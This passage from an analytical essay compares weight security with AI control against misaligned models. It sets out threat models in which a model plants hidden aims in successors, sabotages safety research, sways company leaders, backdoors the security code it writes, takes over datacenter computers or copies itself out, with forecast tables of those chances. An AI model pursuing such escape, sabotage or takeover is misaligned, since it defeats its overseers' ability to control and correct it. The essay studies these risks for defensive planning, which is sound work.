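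A company has to weight these gains by how likely an attempt is. If the model has a one in five chance of being misaligned, better control reduces the risk of sabotage by 0.02, not 0.10. The gain against spies doesn't depend on the model's aims. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) reports that 21 of 27 respondents to a poll from a November 2024 workshop on AI security agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American model before 2030. Attendees probably worry about theft more than most people do, but no comparable poll exists for sabotage by models.

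How bad the outcome would be matters just as much. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen ranked what a misaligned model might do in a 2026 roadmap for AI companies, which they call a very rough draft. *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap*, a summary by another writer, gives their order, from most to least important to prevent:

1. planting hidden aims in future models
2. sabotaging safety research
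3. gaining political influence, for instance over the company's own leaders
4. escaping, or passing the company's know-how to another AI project

Greenblatt and Larsen expect that today's AIs will help train much more powerful ones, which will run in giant datacenters. The best way for a misaligned model to preserve its goals would therefore be to shape its successors, since an escaped copy would have to find enough computing power elsewhere to have a significant effect.

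The ranking is a good reason to value control even where weight security is excellent, since only the fourth item involves anything leaving the company. But the ranking depends on an escaped model staying short of chips. Greenblatt and Larsen name exceptions, such as an escaped model that colludes with another AI project. A foreign government that hosted the model could also supply the chips, and escape would then belong higher on the list.

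### When one cause breaks both

So far we have assumed that security and control fail independently. If security has a 0.5 chance of failing and control has a 0.2 chance, the chance that both fail is 0.1. If whatever breaks control always breaks security too, that chance doubles to 0.2. It can't go higher, because both can't fail more often than control does.

Even a partial overlap in what causes security and control to fail can make joint failure noticeably more likely. Suppose one shared cause has a 0.1 chance of breaking both, and all other failures are independent. If the overall failure chances are still 0.5 and 0.2, the chance of joint failure is about 0.14, compared with 0.1 if there were no shared cause. The shared cause accounts for more than two thirds of that 0.14. Even if the company perfected every other part of its control measures, both would still fail together one time in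 ten.

Where safety needs both defenses to hold, shared causes of failure have the opposite effect. With the same failure chances, both defenses hold 40 percent of the time if failures are independent and 50 percent of the time if they overlap completely, because nothing fails more often when failures coincide. This doesn't justify creating a shared weakness, which would make each failure more likely. But a company worried about escape has more to gain from separating its defenses than a company worried about theft does.

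OpenAI's sandbox was such a shared weakness in July. A more lasting one is that AI writes much of the code that both defenses run on. In an interview about *the 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*, Greenblatt described models that evade the safeguards and use computing power unmonitored "because they’re writing so much of the stuff". Dean adds that by the time models are far better than people at security, they may have written most of the security code, perhaps with backdoors for themselves.

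People can be a shared weakness too. A model that won over the company's leaders could get them to turn off any safeguard. Greenblatt and Larsen compare this to a rogue internal deployment the size of the whole company. A security failure can also become a control failure if an intruder tampers with the training data.

Hobbhahn would like companies to choose measures whose failures are uncorrelated, or even anti-correlated, so that each covers the weaknesses of the others. He admits that in his own plan he mostly stacks up different measures and hopes for the best, and he wants experiments on which ones fail together. One promising candidate is a physical limit on how much data can leave the enclaves that hold the weights, which Thiergart and colleagues call for in the SL5 draft. The limit should work even if the other security measures fail. A model that had written all of the company's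 software would still have to get its weights out through the limited connection.

### Quick measures and slow ones

How soon dangerous models arrive determines which improvements a company can finish in time. Suppose it can take on only one of two projects. Better monitoring would raise c from 0.8 to 0.9 within months. A secure datacenter would raise s from 0.5 to 0.9 but take three years.

The monitoring gains 0.05 both against escape and where theft would undo control. The datacenter gains 0.08 against escape and 0.32 against theft if it is ready in time, and nothing if it is late. It is therefore the better choice against escape only if its chance of being ready in time is above 63 percent, while a 16 percent chance is enough against theft. A company that mainly fears theft should start building even if it will probably finish too late, but one that mainly fears sabotage should choose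 the monitoring regardless of when the datacenter would be ready.

Thiergart and colleagues aim for SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which is uncomfortably close to when automated researchers may arrive. They note that OpenAI expects to have them by 2028.

Governments and companies can also change how much time there is. Greenblatt, Larsen, Dean and three others published *AI 2040* in July 2026, a scenario with several plans that require different amounts of political will. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reproduces estimates by one of the six, Eli Lifland, who is confident that Plan A is much better than the other three but not about the exact figures. The time runs from AI that can automate programming to AI that could take over the world:

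| Plan | What happens | Time available | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% |
| B | The United States sabotages China's AI program to gain time | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| A | Countries agree on a slowdown that they can verify | About 6 years | 72% |

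The six to 12 months RAND allows for reaching SL3 would fit into any of these plans. An SL5 datacenter would fit into Plan C or D only if somebody had started building it years earlier. Five of the authors put the chance of Plan D at 25 to 50 percent and the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15 percent.

### If very capable models are months away

When time is short, the best measures are those a company can adopt with its existing staff and buildings, such as monitoring, upload limits, fewer copies of the weights and tighter permissions for agents. Several of these serve both security and control, so the choice between the two is less stark than the formulas imply.

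Hobbhahn wrote his plan for a company that expects an AI as good as its top researchers by 2027 and won't accept more than three months' delay. He thought SL5 was probably out of reach within two to three years, so the company would have to prioritize the most important security measures. He wanted its security team to get each new model about three months before customers do, to test and strengthen the company's defenses. For control, he would rely mainly on detailed monitoring if models' written reasoning stays honest and readable, and otherwise on methods that don't depend on that reasoning, with the other approach as backup in either case. Since GPT-6 Astra is already harder to monitor, companies may need the methods that don't depend on written reasoning sooner than he hoped.

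The best objection, from a commenter, is that the plan assumes governments won't act in time and so leaves out work that could get them to act, such as demonstrating dangerous abilities to officials and preparing for emergencies. This is a particular problem for the security half of the plan, because Hobbhahn's default scenario has the US government and military protecting the leading project, but nothing in his plan would bring that about. In the workshop poll that Dean reports, 17 of 27 respondents agreed that no company would reach SL5 unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped.

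Dean's forecast shows what a crash program for security might achieve. He wrote it for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about a race between the United States and China. In the scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027, and the US government then helps the company, the fictional OpenBrain, to improve its security. Dean assumes that getting from level 3 to level 5 takes about 12 months even as a top government priority. He also estimated how likely OpenBrain's best model would be to succeed if it turned against the company:

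| | December 2026 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security level of the weights | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| The model takes over some of the company's computers | 1% | 30% | 80% |
| It takes over a whole cluster, including the power controls | Under 1% | 10% | 50% |
| It copies itself out | Under 1% | 4% | 30% |

Dean's figure for security in December 2026 was only slightly too high, judging by the ratings the Financial Times reported. His other figures are much more speculative, since they assume that AI makes research a thousand times faster by the end of 2027.

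The strongest objection to relying on such a program comes from the forecast itself, in which security reaches the highest level but the model still becomes far more likely to succeed, because its abilities grow faster than the defenses. Security does make escape less likely. Dean reduced the chance of escape from 50 to 10 percent for a fictional Chinese company because its weights were at level 5. But a company that spent the whole year on weight security would then have a model that could probably run anything on the company's computers. In some of these cases people could still turn everything off, though not by remote command if the model controlled the switches.

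The roughly ten experts Dean polled estimated how good at hacking a model would have to be to take over its own server in an SL4 datacenter, and how good to escape from the datacenter. On average, they said a takeover would require the skill to do tasks that take a top human team 271 days, and an escape would require the skill to do 303-day tasks. If that's right, escape is only slightly harder than a takeover inside, whereas Shlegeris thinks rogue internal deployments might be much harder to prevent than escapes. With so few participants, the poll is weak evidence against him.

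Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap is for Plan C, in which a responsible company leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months. The company uses control to get safety research out of models it doesn't yet trust. It then pauses and spends most of its lead on making the models trustworthy enough to take over the work. Its security work prioritizes protecting the weights.

Their advice changes if security is bad. If American companies can coordinate, and China makes progress mostly by stealing their models and know-how, slowing down puts the United States at almost no disadvantage, because China can't steal what nobody has built yet. American companies could slow to the pace China would manage on its own and use the extra time for safety. So a failure of security can leave more time for control and alignment, the opposite of what one would expect from s × c. The stolen copies would still be dangerous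 in the meantime, and the arrangement would fail if a single American company refused to slow down.

The best case against Plan C comes from the roadmap itself, which concedes that a misaligned AI takeover is arguably the plan's most likely outcome. According to Hamamoto, *AI 2040* calls it "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", because a slowdown of a few months would leave too little time for understaffed, hurried safety teams that overrate their own results.

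### If they are years away

More time makes slow projects worthwhile, but only if companies start them early. Thiergart and colleagues want a leading company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which requires the shielded buildings and special chips to exist already. A company that builds them can put off the inconvenience of SL5 until its models are dangerous enough to justify it. The think tank IFP has published a proposal for a national sprint toward SL5.

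A company could also build for the wrong threat. Thiergart and colleagues say that the right building standards depend on whether the company wants to guard against only the theft of weights and keys, or also against sabotage, models that act on their own, and the theft of know-how. It has to choose years before anyone knows how the models will behave.

By contrast, a company can install control quickly but may not be able to rely on it for long. Greenblatt and Larsen assume that at some level of ability, control stops working or costs more than the model's work is worth. In the Plan A scenario, countries stop making AI more capable in 2035, when it matches the best human experts, and the case for safety through control begins to reach its limits. The years that follow go into alignment. With a long timeline, control is therefore mostly a way to use models safely while people find something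 better.

Daniel Kokotajlo calls Plan A the least bad plan he knows of in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under the plan, the United States and China would declare their AI chips, inspect each other's datacenters and make almost all AI research public, delaying superintelligence until about 2040. Know-how would no longer be worth stealing because the research would be public, and a thief with stolen weights would have trouble finding a large, uninspected datacenter to run them on.

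Weight security would still matter. In the scenario, each side is confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power. That 1 percent is about 2.8 million H100 chips, by the scenario's figures. If each copy of a one-terabyte model needs 13 chips, that is enough to run more than 200,000 copies.

The deal also depends on a threat. If a country breaks it, the others are supposed to destroy that country's AI datacenters. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives reasons to doubt that they would. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would also discourage the United States from destroying China's datacenters, since China could destroy American ones in return. A country that expected no punishment could return to racing, and a company that had planned on six years might have about one.
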